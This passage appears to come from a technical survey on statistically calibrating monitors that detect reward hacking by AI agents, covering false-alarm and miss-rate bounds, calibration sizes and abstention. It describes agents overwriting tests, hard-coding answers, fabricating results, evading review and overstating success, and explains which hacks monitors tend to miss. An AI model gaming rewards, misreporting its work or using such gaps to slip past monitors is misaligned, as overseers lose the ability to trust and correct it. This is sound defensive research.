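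Bista and colleagues also measured how calibration set size affects the realised false-alarm rate, by drawing smaller sets from the 2,000 emails. With BERT and 100 calibration emails, the rate averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, so some draws exceeded the 1% target. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation was 0.2 points. They recommend using at least 1,000 calibration emails, and full human review until that many are available.

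The same p-values can trigger different responses at different thresholds. In ConformalGuard, an email with a p-value above 10% passes automatically. An email goes to an analyst if its p-value is between 1% and 10%, and to a specialist if it is between 0.5% and 1%. The system blocks emails at 0.5% or below. The same proof bounds the false-alarm rate at each threshold, so on average at most 10% of legitimate emails go to an analyst or get a stricter response, and at most 0.5% are blocked. In reinforcement learning, a trainer could use the same scheme to send mildly suspicious runs to a person and remove the reward only from the most suspicious ones.

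### A bound for all honest runs together

A 5% bound on the false-alarm rate over all honest runs allows much higher rates for some kinds of run. Suppose nine tenths of a policy's honest runs are successes and one tenth are failures. A detector that flags no successes and half of the failures has a false-alarm rate of 5%. If a trainer penalizes flagged runs, the policy will lose reward for half of its honest failures. This pattern is plausible, since one of the prompts Kezendirane tested flagged 20 of 35 honest failures. Kezendirane reported false alarms separately for honest failures and honest successes, and set a 20% limit for the failures.

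Gao found that false alarms were similarly concentrated in one type of task. At a threshold calibrated for a 5% false-alarm rate, a monitor that read the agent's visible history raised false alarms in 2 of 75 test cases, or 2.7%. Both were among the 14 cases in which the agent used the messaging application Slack, a rate of 14%. Two alarms are too few to estimate the rate for Slack precisely, but the pooled rate of 2.7% doesn't establish that the Slack rate is below 5%.

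To bound the false-alarm rate within each group, a developer can calibrate each group separately. In the procedure Angelopoulos and Bates describe, the developer splits the calibration runs by group, computes a threshold for each group, and judges a new run by its own group's threshold. This requires knowing which group the new run belongs to. Task type and length are easy to determine, but the honesty of an apparent success is unknown, since the detector is meant to determine it. When a new run's group is unknown, the developer can apply the highest of the group thresholds to every run. This keeps every group's false-alarm rate within the bound, but the detector will miss more hacks.

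Every group needs its own calibration set. For six task types, the high-probability guarantee at 5% takes at least 6 × 59 = 354 honest runs, which gives 95% confidence in each bound separately. Dividing the permitted 5% chance of failure among the six types gives 95% confidence that all the bounds hold at once, but raises the minimum to 94 runs per type, or 564 in total. If a task type makes up only 2% of honest runs, random sampling takes about 2,950 labelled honest runs to yield 59 of that type, so it is better to sample it deliberately. Kezendirane's 35 honest failures would be enough for the average guarantee at 5% but too few for the high-probability one.

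More sophisticated methods have the same limitation. Duchi analyses one that fits the thresholds for all groups together. A group's false-alarm rate can still exceed α by an amount that depends mainly on how many calibration runs the group has, shrinking roughly as one over the square root of that number. Duchi also cites a lower bound showing that methods of this kind cannot do much better in general.

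At the extreme, each run would be its own group, and the bound would hold for every individual run. Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data, and Yang and Hong draw the same conclusion for insurance claims. So when the detector flags a user's run, the developer cannot tell the user that the chance of a false alarm on that run was at most 5%.

### Conformal bounds for reward hacking itself

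Researchers have applied conformal bounds to several other kinds of monitor. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) bounds the chance that a monitor raises any false alarm during a successful robot run. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) studies signals that predict whether a language model's answer to a math problem is correct, and bounds the share of wrong answers among those accepted.

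There appears to be only one published result for reward hacking, and it covers a narrow case. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies training in which a reward model scores the responses of the model being trained, called the policy. Both are language models that represent text as numbered tokens, but their vocabularies differ. If the training system passes the policy's token numbers straight to the reward model, the reward model receives different text from what a user would see. The policy can then learn to produce sequences of numbers that earn a high score even though the response a user would see is poor.

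To detect this, Tian and colleagues score each response twice, once from the raw token numbers and once after converting them to text and encoding that text in the reward model's own vocabulary. The difference between the two scores is the suspicion score. They collected responses to 1,000 calibration prompts, used 70% of them to put the differences on a common scale across six contexts, and used the remaining 300 to set the threshold. Responses above the threshold count for less in training, and no person reviews them. By the same rank argument as above, a clean response loses weight with probability at most α.

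If a hack raises both scores equally, the difference does not change, and Tian and colleagues prove that no test based on the difference can do better than guessing. Flattery that the reward model scores highly in plain text would be such a hack. The bound also assumes that clean responses during training are exchangeable with the calibration responses, and Tian and colleagues note that training does not ensure this. Their second experiment, on medical answers graded against a list of criteria, used a fixed threshold to which the conformal guarantee does not apply.

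The first experiment went well, but it provides little evidence about the conformal threshold. Without protection, the score from the raw token numbers rose from −1.9 to 9.6 while responses grew to the maximum length. With the new method, the score of the actual text rose from 3.1 to 4.9. But that run also trained the policy directly on the text score, which removes most of the incentive to exploit the token numbers. The average weight of its responses stayed between 0.985 and 1, so the threshold had little effect on most of them.

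## Can the miss rate be bounded as well, and for which hacks?

The ranking argument that bounds false alarms also bounds misses, with labelled hacks in place of labelled honest runs. Suppose the calibration set contains m hacks. When a new run arrives with score s, compute

p₁ = (1 + number of labelled hacks scoring at or below s) / (m + 1)

and clear the run only if p₁ ≤ α₁, where α₁ is the highest acceptable miss rate. The rule then clears a new hack with probability at most α₁, provided that the hack is exchangeable with the labelled ones.

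With 41 labelled hacks and α₁ = 10%, the rule clears a run only if at most three labelled hacks score at or below the run's score. Suppose the five lowest hack scores are 12, 30, 41, 55 and 58. A new run that scores 50 has p₁ = 4/42 = 9.5%, so the rule clears it. A run that scores 56 has p₁ = 5/42 = 11.9%, so the rule flags it.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, calibrate a monitor this way and say they know of no earlier tool for monitoring language models with a guaranteed miss rate. They tested it on wrong answers to mathematics problems, not on reward hacking. The miss rate stayed at the level they set, but setting it low produced many false alarms.

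### Known kinds in known proportions

The bound assumes that future hacks come from the same mixture as the labelled ones. Suppose 80% of the labelled hacks overwrite the tests and 20% hard-code the answers, and the calibrated detector misses 2% of the overwriting hacks and 30% of the hard-coding ones. Its overall miss rate is 7.6%. If the policy shifts towards hard-coding and the proportions reverse, the overall miss rate rises to 24.4%, even though the miss rate for each kind of hack is unchanged.

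Differences this large between kinds of hack are realistic. In Quan and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3.5 Flash correctly classified 99% of the examples about tampering with reward code, but only 72% of those about interfering with the test environment, of which there were at most 43. Detection also varies with the policy that produced the hacks. When Bercovich and colleagues deleted the agents' remarks from the Terminal Wrench hacks, the AUROC was 0.95 for hacks by GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for hacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though both models were given the same instruction to look for shortcuts.

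As with groups of honest runs, a developer can keep the bound from depending on the proportions of each kind of hack by calibrating a threshold for each kind and using the strictest (here, the lowest). With eight kinds, a 5% bound requires at least 8 × 19 = 152 labelled hacks for the average guarantee, or 8 × 59 = 472 for 95% confidence in each bound. The lowest threshold will also flag more honest runs.

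No threshold can be calibrated for a kind of hack that nobody has labelled. The 14 attempts that Kezendirane's fixed rules caught would support a bound of 1/15, or 6.7%, on the average miss rate. That bound would have been correct for hacks like those 14, but it would not have applied to the new trick, which the rules missed every time. Training can also produce new kinds of hack.

How people search for hacks also affects which ones they label. For METR's *MALT* (2025), researchers looked for reward hacking by checking anomalous scores, searching transcripts for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and running automated classifiers. They then reviewed every hit by hand. Such a search would probably not find a hack with an ordinary score and innocuous wording, and a detector that reads the transcript may well miss it too. Suppose a search can find 80% of a policy's hacks, and the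 calibrated detector clears 5% of those. If the detector also clears all the hacks the search cannot find, its true miss rate is 0.8 × 5% + 20% = 24%.

### Forty-one natural hacks

Labelled hacks are much scarcer than honest runs. HackBench, the benchmark in *Aligning Autoresearch*, contains 169 transcripts of agents doing machine-learning research, each with at least one hack. In 41, the agent hacked of its own accord. The researchers inserted the hacks in the other 128 because, in early experiments, agents rarely hacked when the instructions forbade it. The hacks that did occur were of only a few types, such as making up results or reporting only the best random seeds.

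Finding the natural hacks was laborious. GPT-5.6 Sol screened each transcript in eight chunks, and people then audited the candidates. The median transcript in HackBench has over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of a hack. Of the eight models tested at identifying these commands, Claude Opus 5 did best, finding 73% of them on average.

The number of labelled hacks, m, limits how low a miss rate anyone can certify. The strictest usable rule clears only runs that score below every labelled hack. By the same calculation as for honest runs, its miss rate averages at most 1/(m + 1), and with independent draws it is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/m) with 95% confidence.

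| Labelled hacks | Lowest average bound | Lowest bound at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 (Kezendirane's attempts) | 6.7% | 19.3% |
| 41 (natural hacks in HackBench) | 2.4% | 7.0% |
| 103 (unprompted reward hacks in MALT) | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| 299 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

These figures are optimistic. HackBench covers only 13 tasks, so its 41 natural hacks include several attempts at the same task, which may not be independent. MALT's hacks come from a collection covering 21 models, so the number from any single policy is probably much smaller than 103. The strictest rule is also sensitive to outliers, because the lowest-scoring hack alone sets the threshold. If 40 hacks score above 60 and one scores 5, the detector can clear only runs that score below 5.

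### Prompted and inserted hacks

Hacks are much easier to collect when agents are told to produce them. All 3,632 hacks in Terminal Wrench came from agents that had been told to look for a way around the tests. If these hacks were independent and exchangeable with natural ones, there would be enough of them to certify a miss rate below 0.1%, but hacks produced on instruction may differ from natural ones.

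MALT also has 1,505 prompted runs, but most of these show sabotage or deliberate underperformance, so they are poor substitutes for reward hacks. METR warns that its prompted examples are often obvious and that agents may be capable of subtler behaviour. The prompted agents often mentioned their instructions in their reasoning, and METR had another model remove those remarks.

HackBench's inserted hacks avoid this problem. GLM-5.2 added hacking commands to an honest transcript and changed later outputs to match their effects. Two other models checked each result, and people settled their disagreements. This method gives exact labels and lets researchers choose the type of hack. However, the agent's original commands stay the same, so it carries on as if it had never hacked. That might make the inserted commands stand out, or make them harder to notice because nothing else in the run looks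 suspicious.

The bound holds even if substitutes aren't exchangeable with natural hacks, as long as they are harder to detect, meaning that at any threshold the detector misses at least as large a share of them as of natural hacks. Developers could therefore make inserted hacks subtle, but they would need natural hacks to confirm that the inserted ones were harder to detect.

Suppose a developer sets a threshold using the 128 inserted hacks and then tests it on the 41 natural ones. If the detector catches all 41, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate for natural hacks is 7.0%, the same as without the inserted hacks. If it misses two, the limit is about 15%. Inserted hacks help in choosing a threshold and cover types that the natural ones lack. But without an assumption about how inserted and natural hacks compare, the developer cannot use the inserted ones to certify a lower miss rate on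 natural hacks.

### One threshold for both errors

The bound on false alarms sets a minimum for the threshold, and the bound on misses sets a maximum. In the earlier example with 199 honest runs, the detector could flag only runs that scored above 74. In the example with 41 hacks, it has to flag every run that scores 55 or more, so no single threshold can meet both bounds. A detector that can abstain could use both thresholds and send the runs that score between them to a person.

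Whether the two requirements conflict depends on how well the score separates hacks from honest runs. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 0.96, a threshold that holds either the false alarm rate or the miss rate to 5% leaves the other at about 20%. Getting both rates down to 5% requires an AUROC of about 0.99.

More elaborate decision rules cannot overcome this limit. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies monitors that block an agent's actions before they take effect. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best possible test between two alternatives, to show that each miss rate implies a minimum rate of blocking legitimate actions. No threshold, ensemble or wrapper using the same information can go below that minimum. A better score can help if the current one wastes some of that information. Additional information,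 such as the grader's records, can also help.

Ray also tested 23 language models as judges on 97 legitimate instructions and 35 malicious ones, calibrating on half the data at a time. With a 5% target for the miss rate, every judge had to block everything. The sample size alone explains this, because calibrating on at most 18 malicious instructions can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/19, or about 5.3%, without blocking everything. With a 10% target, a judge based on Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of malicious instructions but blocked 78% of legitimate ones. Its AUROC was 0.81, so the small sample and the weak score both contributed to the overblocking.

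### When one run in fifty is a hack

When hacks are rare, most alarms are false, as in the invented example of 1,000 runs. On the complete Terminal Wrench transcripts, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of hacks at a 5% false alarm rate. If 2% of runs were hacks, only a quarter of its flags would be correct. Without the agents' remarks, GPT-5.4 caught 44% of hacks, which would lower the share of correct flags to 15%.

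Benchmarks cannot supply the 2%, because their creators choose how many hacks to include. METR says that the frequency of labels in MALT is not a meaningful estimate of how common the behaviour is. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives figures from real use for two related behaviours. A language-model judge reviewed sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations with coding agents, and found severe cases of evading monitoring or review in 1.9% of them and of overstating success in 1.8%. Because false alarms could easily distort the count of such rare behaviour, a second model argued against each severe finding and decided whether to overturn it.

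If 2% of runs are hacks, a detector that catches 82% of them needs a false-alarm rate of about 1.7% for half of its flags to be correct, and about 0.19% for 90% to be correct. Calibrating to 0.19% takes roughly 540 honest runs for the average guarantee and 1,600 for the high-probability one. The detector would also have to improve to keep catching 82% of hacks at the higher threshold this rate requires.

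### Bounding the share of false flags

If the main concern is how much time reviewers waste, it makes sense to directly bound the share of flags that are false. The expected value of this share, counted as zero when there are no flags, is the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this rate for a batch of N runs.

The detector computes a p-value for each of the N runs from the honest calibration runs, as in the rule for false alarms. It then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most qk/N, where q is the highest acceptable false discovery rate, and flags the k runs with the smallest p-values. If nearly all N runs are honest, about Nt of them will have a p-value of t or less by chance. If k runs have p-values that low, the share of false flags is therefore about Nt/k, which is at most q when t ≤ qk/N.

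Suppose a batch of 1,000 runs contains 20 hacks, q is 20%, and there are 999 separate honest runs for calibration. The limit for the k-th smallest p-value is 0.0002k. Suppose also that 21 runs have p-values of 0.004 or less, and two more have p-values of 0.005. The limit is 0.0042 at k = 21, so all 21 runs qualify, but it is only 0.0046 at k = 23, so the other two do not. If no larger k qualifies, the procedure flags 21 runs, about four of which will be honest. A fixed 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 49 honest runs.

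The p-values in a batch are not independent, because they share a calibration set. If the honest runs in that set have unusually low scores, every new run gets a p-value that is too small. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this dependence the main challenge in controlling the false discovery rate. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) proves that the dependence is of a positive kind under which the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works, keeping the false discovery rate to at most q times the share of honest runs in the batch.

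Other ways of combining the p-values can fail. Bates and colleagues show this for Fisher's method, a standard test that could be used to check whether a batch contains any hacks. With large samples and a batch three times the size of the calibration set, the test raises false alarms 20.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee needs no labelled hacks, so it holds even when the batch contains new kinds of hack. But it limits only the share of flags that are false, not the number of hacks missed. It also needs a large calibration set. With 199 honest runs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005, so the procedure would flag nothing in the example unless at least 25 runs outscored the whole calibration set.

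The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for, say, 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration runs, the adjustment raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046, so the procedure would flag nothing in the example. Simulations in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (2025) indicate that small adversarial changes to the data can also break the control of false discoveries, even with conformal p-values.

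*Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) shows that a conformal guarantee for individual cases can mislead when the target is rare. In one collection of molecules, 3% were active against HIV. Of the molecules that a conformal method labelled active with 90% confidence, about 80% were inactive. At 99% confidence, more than 35% were inactive.

Jin and Candès's method applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to p-values computed from a labelled sample of both classes. They note that it can be reversed to bound the share of bad cases among those filtered out. For reward hacking, the reversed method would bound the share of hacks among cleared runs.

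Suppose people label 1,000 randomly chosen runs and find 20 hacks, and the developer wants at most 0.5% of cleared runs to be hacks. To compute a new run's p-value, the procedure counts how many of those 20 hacks score at or below the new run, adds one, and divides the total by 1,001. If the procedure clears 95% of new runs, the p-value limit is 0.5% × 95%, or 0.475%, so it can clear any run with at most three of the 20 hacks at or below its score. The 0.5% bound holds as long as new runs resemble the labelled sample, including in how often the policy hacks. But a new hack has a 4 in 21 chance of scoring low enough to be cleared, so the detector would miss about 19% of hacks.

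## What counts as one case when an agent takes hundreds of steps?

So far, each run has had one suspicion score. A detector that checks an agent while it works scores every step, such as a command or a tool call, and can raise an alarm after any of them. If it flags 5% of honest steps, it will usually flag far more than 5% of honest runs.

If a detector flags each step of an honest run with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 5%, this is 40% for ten steps and 64% for twenty. The median transcript in HackBench has 264 commands, and at that length practically every honest run would set off an alarm. Keeping the false-alarm rate per run at 5% would require a rate per command of about 0.02%.

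Gao also gives bounds that hold without independence. The rate per run is at least p, because an alarm at any step flags the run. It is at most np, because the chance of at least one alarm cannot exceed the sum of the chances at each step. For ten steps and p = 5%, the rate per run is between 5% and 50%. It is 5% if the same 5% of runs set off an alarm at every step, and 50% if no run sets off more than one alarm. Labelling more steps would not narrow this range.

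Most agents probably fall between these extremes, because each step builds on the ones before it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) finds that an agent's errors at different steps of a run are correlated. It also gives a counterexample in which confidence estimates are accurate for each step but wrong for the run as a whole.

The calibration unit should be whatever people spend time reviewing. If a reviewer reads the whole run after the first alarm, ten alarms in one run take about as much review time as one, so the unit is the run. The unit is also the run in training if a single alarm removes the reward for the whole run. If a system attempts each task ten times, and a person reviews all ten attempts after an alarm on any of them, the unit is the task.

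### One score per run

A detector raises an alarm somewhere in a run exactly when the run's highest step score exceeds the threshold. A developer can therefore use the highest step score as the run's score and apply the same rank rule as before, with one score per honest calibration run. The steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, because the proof requires only that the runs be exchangeable.

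The alternative is to calibrate every step separately and divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the steps (a Bonferroni correction). Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, compared the two methods on a detector of pictures copied from the training data, using an image generator that builds each picture in 18 steps. For a 5% target, dividing the rate requires at least 18/0.05 − 1 = 359 honest calibration runs, while calibrating on each run's highest score requires at least 19. With 383 calibration runs, dividing the rate flagged about 2% of honest runs, and using the highest score flagged 4% to 5%. Both methods caught over 99% of the copies, but Jing and colleagues had left out borderline pictures, which made the copies easier to recognise. For an agent that takes 264 steps, dividing the same 5% rate would require at least 5,279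 honest runs.

Scoring each run by its highest step score makes long honest runs more likely to be flagged than short ones, because they have more chances to produce a high score. Suppose half of the honest runs have 10 steps and half have 100, and alarms at different steps are independent. A threshold that flags 5% of all honest runs will flag about 0.9% of the short ones and 9.1% of the long ones. Separate thresholds for short and long runs would fix this for finished runs, but not for a detector that works during the run, when the final length is still unknown.

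### Conformal risk control

The rank rule treats every honest run as either flagged or not. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend it to losses of any size, as long as the loss has a maximum, B, and never falls when the detector becomes more sensitive. With n calibration runs and a target α, the developer chooses the most sensitive threshold for which

n/(n + 1) × (average loss on the calibration runs) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

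The expected loss on the next run is then at most α. To bound false alarms per run, we set the loss to 1 if any step of an honest run raised an alarm and to 0 otherwise, so B = 1. With 199 honest runs and α = 5%, the rule allows alarms on at most nine of them, since (9 + 1)/200 = 5%. The rank rule gives the same threshold.

If we also knew the new run's loss at every threshold, we could choose the most sensitive threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 runs was at most α. Because the runs are exchangeable, the new run is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that threshold would be at most α. We don't know the new run's loss, so the rule uses the worst case, B. This can only make the detector less sensitive, which cannot increase the loss, so the bound still holds.

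The loss can also measure review time. Suppose each alarm takes a reviewer two minutes, nobody spends more than 30 minutes on one run (B = 30), and the team can spend an average of one minute per honest run (α = 1). With 199 honest calibration runs, the developer can lower the threshold until the alarms on those runs would take 170 minutes in total to review, since (170 + 30)/200 = 1.

The rule does not work for a quantity that can either rise or fall as the threshold increases, such as the share of alarms that are false. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can then be arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) recovers a guarantee for procedures whose results change little when one calibration run is left out. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) describes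 a way to improve the original rule while keeping its guarantee.

Schirmer and colleagues used conformal risk control to monitor language models while they write. After each step, a second model, the verifier, estimates the probability that the output is correct or harmless, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold. They also tested a version with a high-probability guarantee.

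In one test, the monitor had to detect wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The solutions came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and a small Mistral model, which solved 26%. Two other tests used harmful replies from a dataset called FineHarm and conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into giving harmful answers. The false-alarm rate stayed within the target in all three tests.

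The share of bad outputs that the monitor caught depended on the verifier. On FineHarm, where the verifier had been trained for that task, the monitor caught nearly all of them. On the provoked conversations, where the verifier was a general-purpose safety model, it caught fewer than 80%. Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the mathematics verifier with the probabilities that the Mistral model assigned to its own words, which took almost no extra computation to collect. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, the monitor then caught about half of the wrong solutions, down from over 90%.

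Agents that use tools are closer to the reward-hacking case. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) set a threshold of this kind on four agent benchmarks to warn early that a run would fail. With a 10% target for false alarms, their monitor caught 56% to 93% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark. They calibrated it on runs that had passed the benchmark's own check. This is reasonable for predicting failure, but runs that hack the reward also pass the check. In their customer-service data, 21 of the 265 passing runs had broken one of the task's rules. A detector of reward hacking therefore needs calibration runs that an audit has shown to be free of reward hacking.

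### Betting against an honest run

Repeating a test increases the chance of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this effect in software that evaluates language models. A standard test for drift at the 5% significance level, repeated after every observation, raised false alarms on 75% of the streams without drift in one dataset and 67% in another. A test designed for continuous checking raised false alarms on 3%.

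*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains such tests as a betting game. A bettor starts with 1 unit and bets all their current money on each step's score, at odds that are fair if the run is honest. Suppose a step's score is high 10% of the time in honest runs and 40% of the time in hacks. The bettor's money is multiplied by 40/10 = 4 after a high score and by 60/90 = 2/3 after a low one. In an honest run, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the bettor cannot expect to make money. In a hack, the average multiplier is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 2.

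The detector raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% target. If the first four scores are high, high, low and high, the wealth becomes 4, 16, 10.7 and then 42.7, so the detector raises the alarm at the fourth step.

Suppose the bettor stops on reaching 20. If the run is honest, every bet is fair, so the expected wealth at the end is at most 1. The chance of reaching 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would make the expected wealth exceed 1. This result, Ville's inequality, holds however long the run is and however often the wealth is checked. The bettor's wealth is an example of an e-process, a quantity that is never negative and whose expected value in an honest run is at most 1 no matter when one stops.

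This test needs no calibration set if the odds are exactly fair, but setting fair odds requires the true probabilities of the scores, which nobody knows in practice. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) estimates these probabilities by training a small classifier for each step number on labelled runs. Because errors in the estimates invalidate the exact guarantee, the method also records the highest wealth reached in each successful calibration run and sets the threshold from those values, which gives a high-probability guarantee. It therefore also calibrates one score per run, using accumulated evidence instead of the raw step score.

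Sadhuka and colleagues found that their method, the e-valuator, worked better than a single threshold on the verifier's raw scores. With a 40% target for false alarms, the e-valuator caught 78% of failing runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that agents answered using tools, and the threshold caught 36%. But the e-valuator's false-alarm rate was 31%, while the threshold's was only 12%, far below the target. The verifier was a language model that stated its probabilities in text, so ties between round numbers may explain much of the gap.

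Schirmer and colleagues compared the same two approaches using scores that a model computes directly, which should produce few ties. On the mathematics problems, the e-valuator and the single threshold with a high-probability guarantee caught about the same share of wrong solutions. A version of the e-valuator that used the 1/α threshold and estimated odds exceeded its false-alarm targets of both 5% and 10% on the Mistral model's solutions.

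The two studies disagree about which method detects wrong solutions faster. Sadhuka and colleagues report that, at a 30% target, the e-valuator detected wrong mathematics solutions after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods. Schirmer and colleagues found that the single threshold was faster. The studies used different models and verifiers. Both averaged the delay only over the wrong solutions that each monitor caught, so a monitor looks slower if it catches additional ones late.

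The single threshold looks like the better starting point for reward hacking. Estimating the bettor's odds requires labelled hacks, which are scarce, and the bettor can lose nearly everything before the hack begins. In the example above, ten low scores in a row reduce the wealth to 0.017, and it then takes six high scores in a row to reach 20. In the median HackBench transcript, only one command is part of a hack, and a threshold on the highest score can catch the hack if that command scores high enough. The bettor could hedge by dividing the initial money among 264 possible starting points, but a single share would then have to grow about 5,000-fold to trigger an alarm on its own.

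### Several attempts at one task

Developers often have an agent attempt the same task many times. Honest runs of one task tend to have similar scores, so ten runs of one task contain less information than one run of each of ten tasks. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, address this problem by giving every group of observations the same total weight. Applied to K tasks and a new run with score s from a new task, their method amounts to computing

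p = (1 + sum over the K tasks of the share of the task's honest runs scoring at or above s) / (K + 1)

and flagging the run if p ≤ α.

Suppose there are 39 tasks with ten honest runs each. A new run outscores all of these runs except the ten from one task and five from another. Then p = (1 + 1 + 0.5)/40 = 6.25%, so the run is not flagged at 5%. If the 390 runs were treated as separate cases, p would be 16/391 = 4.1% and the run would be flagged. With only three tasks, p could never be below 1/4, however many times the agent attempted each one.

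Gao's audit of monitors that read a model's activations shows how much the choice of unit matters. The main test used an agent based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in AgentDojo, an environment where some tool outputs contain planted instructions. Gao ran each case ten times and counted it as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any run in which the agent had not carried out the planted instruction.

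This helps explain how the probe described earlier, with an AUROC of 0.92, could catch none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% setting. The AUROC compares single attempts, but the threshold had to be high enough that in about 95% of cases no safe attempt raised an alarm. Gao recalibrated another monitor, which reads the agent's visible history, with fewer attempts per case. At the 5% setting, it caught 36% of positive cases with one attempt each, 19% with three, 9% with five and 5% with ten. The trend is only approximate, because the number of positive cases also changed, from 14 with one attempt to 38 with ten.

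At the 10% setting, three other versions of the monitor exceeded their target on the same test, with false-alarm rates of 18.7% to 20.0% (14 to 15 of 75 cases). Gao calculates that 14 or more false alarms would have only a 0.17% probability if the 100 calibration cases and the test cases were independent draws from the same source. One possible explanation is that the two sets used different user tasks. Another is that cases sharing a user task may have correlated scores, so the 100 calibration cases provided less information than 100 independent ones would. Under either explanation, the guarantee's assumptions failed even though the agent and the monitors had not changed.

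Scoring many steps cannot make up for having too few independent units. Gao's web-application test produced 2,237 scored actions from 173 runs, but it had too few honest units to certify any threshold.

The results were better in two settings where each case was a single request. There, monitors that combined activations with text kept false alarms within both targets and caught 64% to 78% of positive cases. Gao's four settings cover planted instructions, high-stakes requests, refusals and failures at web tasks, but not reward hacking.

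## When should the detector abstain and hand the run to a person?

A detector that is allowed to abstain can keep both its false-alarm rate and its miss rate low, but reviewers must spend time on the runs it hands over. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces most of the theory of abstention, also called selective prediction, to papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970.

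Chow's rule applies when we know each run's probability of being a hack. The detector gives the more probable verdict if that verdict's probability is at least 1 − λ, and abstains otherwise. We can read λ as the loss from a review divided by the loss from a wrong verdict. If a wrong verdict is as bad as ten reviews, λ is 10%, and the detector should hand the run to a person whenever its verdict has more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

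In this form, the rule treats a missed hack and a false alarm as equally bad, which works badly when hacks are rare. Suppose honest scores follow N(0,1), a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, hack scores follow N(2,1), and 20 of 1,000 runs are hacks. With λ = 10%, Chow's rule clears every run that scores below about 1.85, because each has less than a 10% chance of being a hack. It therefore clears about nine of the 20 hacks. Weighting misses more heavily would lower this threshold, but the rule would still need correct probabilities.

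### Certifying a threshold

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) drops the assumption that the probabilities are correct. Its method needs only a confidence score and a labelled sample of independent cases. The user chooses a target error rate for the cases the detector decides, and a small probability δ. The method then searches for a confidence threshold whose true error rate exceeds the target with probability at most δ.

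To check one threshold, count the labelled cases it would decide, n, and the wrong verdicts among them, k. Then find the error rate b at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of exactly δ:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

This b is an upper limit on the true error rate, and the threshold passes if b is at or below the target. With δ = 5% and a 2% target, a threshold with no errors needs at least 149 decided cases to pass.

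That calculation is valid only for one threshold chosen in advance. Geifman and El-Yaniv search for the best threshold by repeatedly halving the range of candidates, and they divide δ among the thresholds they try. With 1,000 labelled cases, the search tests ten thresholds at 0.5% each, so a threshold that produces no errors now needs at least 263 decided cases to pass.

One test of the method used an image classifier that was wrong on about 6.5% of the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. With a target error rate of 2% and δ = 0.1%, the classifier labeled 85% of the test images and was wrong on 1.5% of those.

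The evidence on reward hacking is much more limited. Five of the 92 BenchShield verdicts counted earlier were wrong. Even if the verdicts came from independent runs and the abstention rule was fixed in advance, the 95% upper limit on the system's error rate would be about 11%.

### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

Requiring a detector to be more confident before it decides doesn't always lower the error rate among the runs it decides. If it decides 100 runs and gets ten wrong, a stricter threshold that removes one correct verdict leaves ten errors in 99 runs. Ordinary conformal risk control therefore doesn't apply to this error rate.

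Picking the threshold that looks best on the sample is also risky. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) show in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* that with m candidate thresholds and n calibration cases, the expected loss can exceed its target by an amount of order √(log m / n). For 100 candidates and 1,000 cases, that is about 7 percentage points, up to a constant factor.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids this problem without dividing δ. The developer tests the thresholds from strictest to most lenient, each at the full δ, stops at the first failure, and uses the last threshold that passed. Here is an invented example with 1,000 labelled runs, a 5% target and δ = 5%.

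| Runs decided | Wrong verdicts | Error rate in the sample | Upper limit | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 3.8% | pass |
| 400 | 12 | 3.0% | 4.8% | pass |
| 600 | 22 | 3.7% | 5.2% | fail, stop |
| 800 | 26 | 3.3% | 4.5% | not tested |

The developer uses the threshold at which the detector decides 400 runs. The threshold at which it decides 800 would have passed, but skipping ahead to it would break the guarantee.

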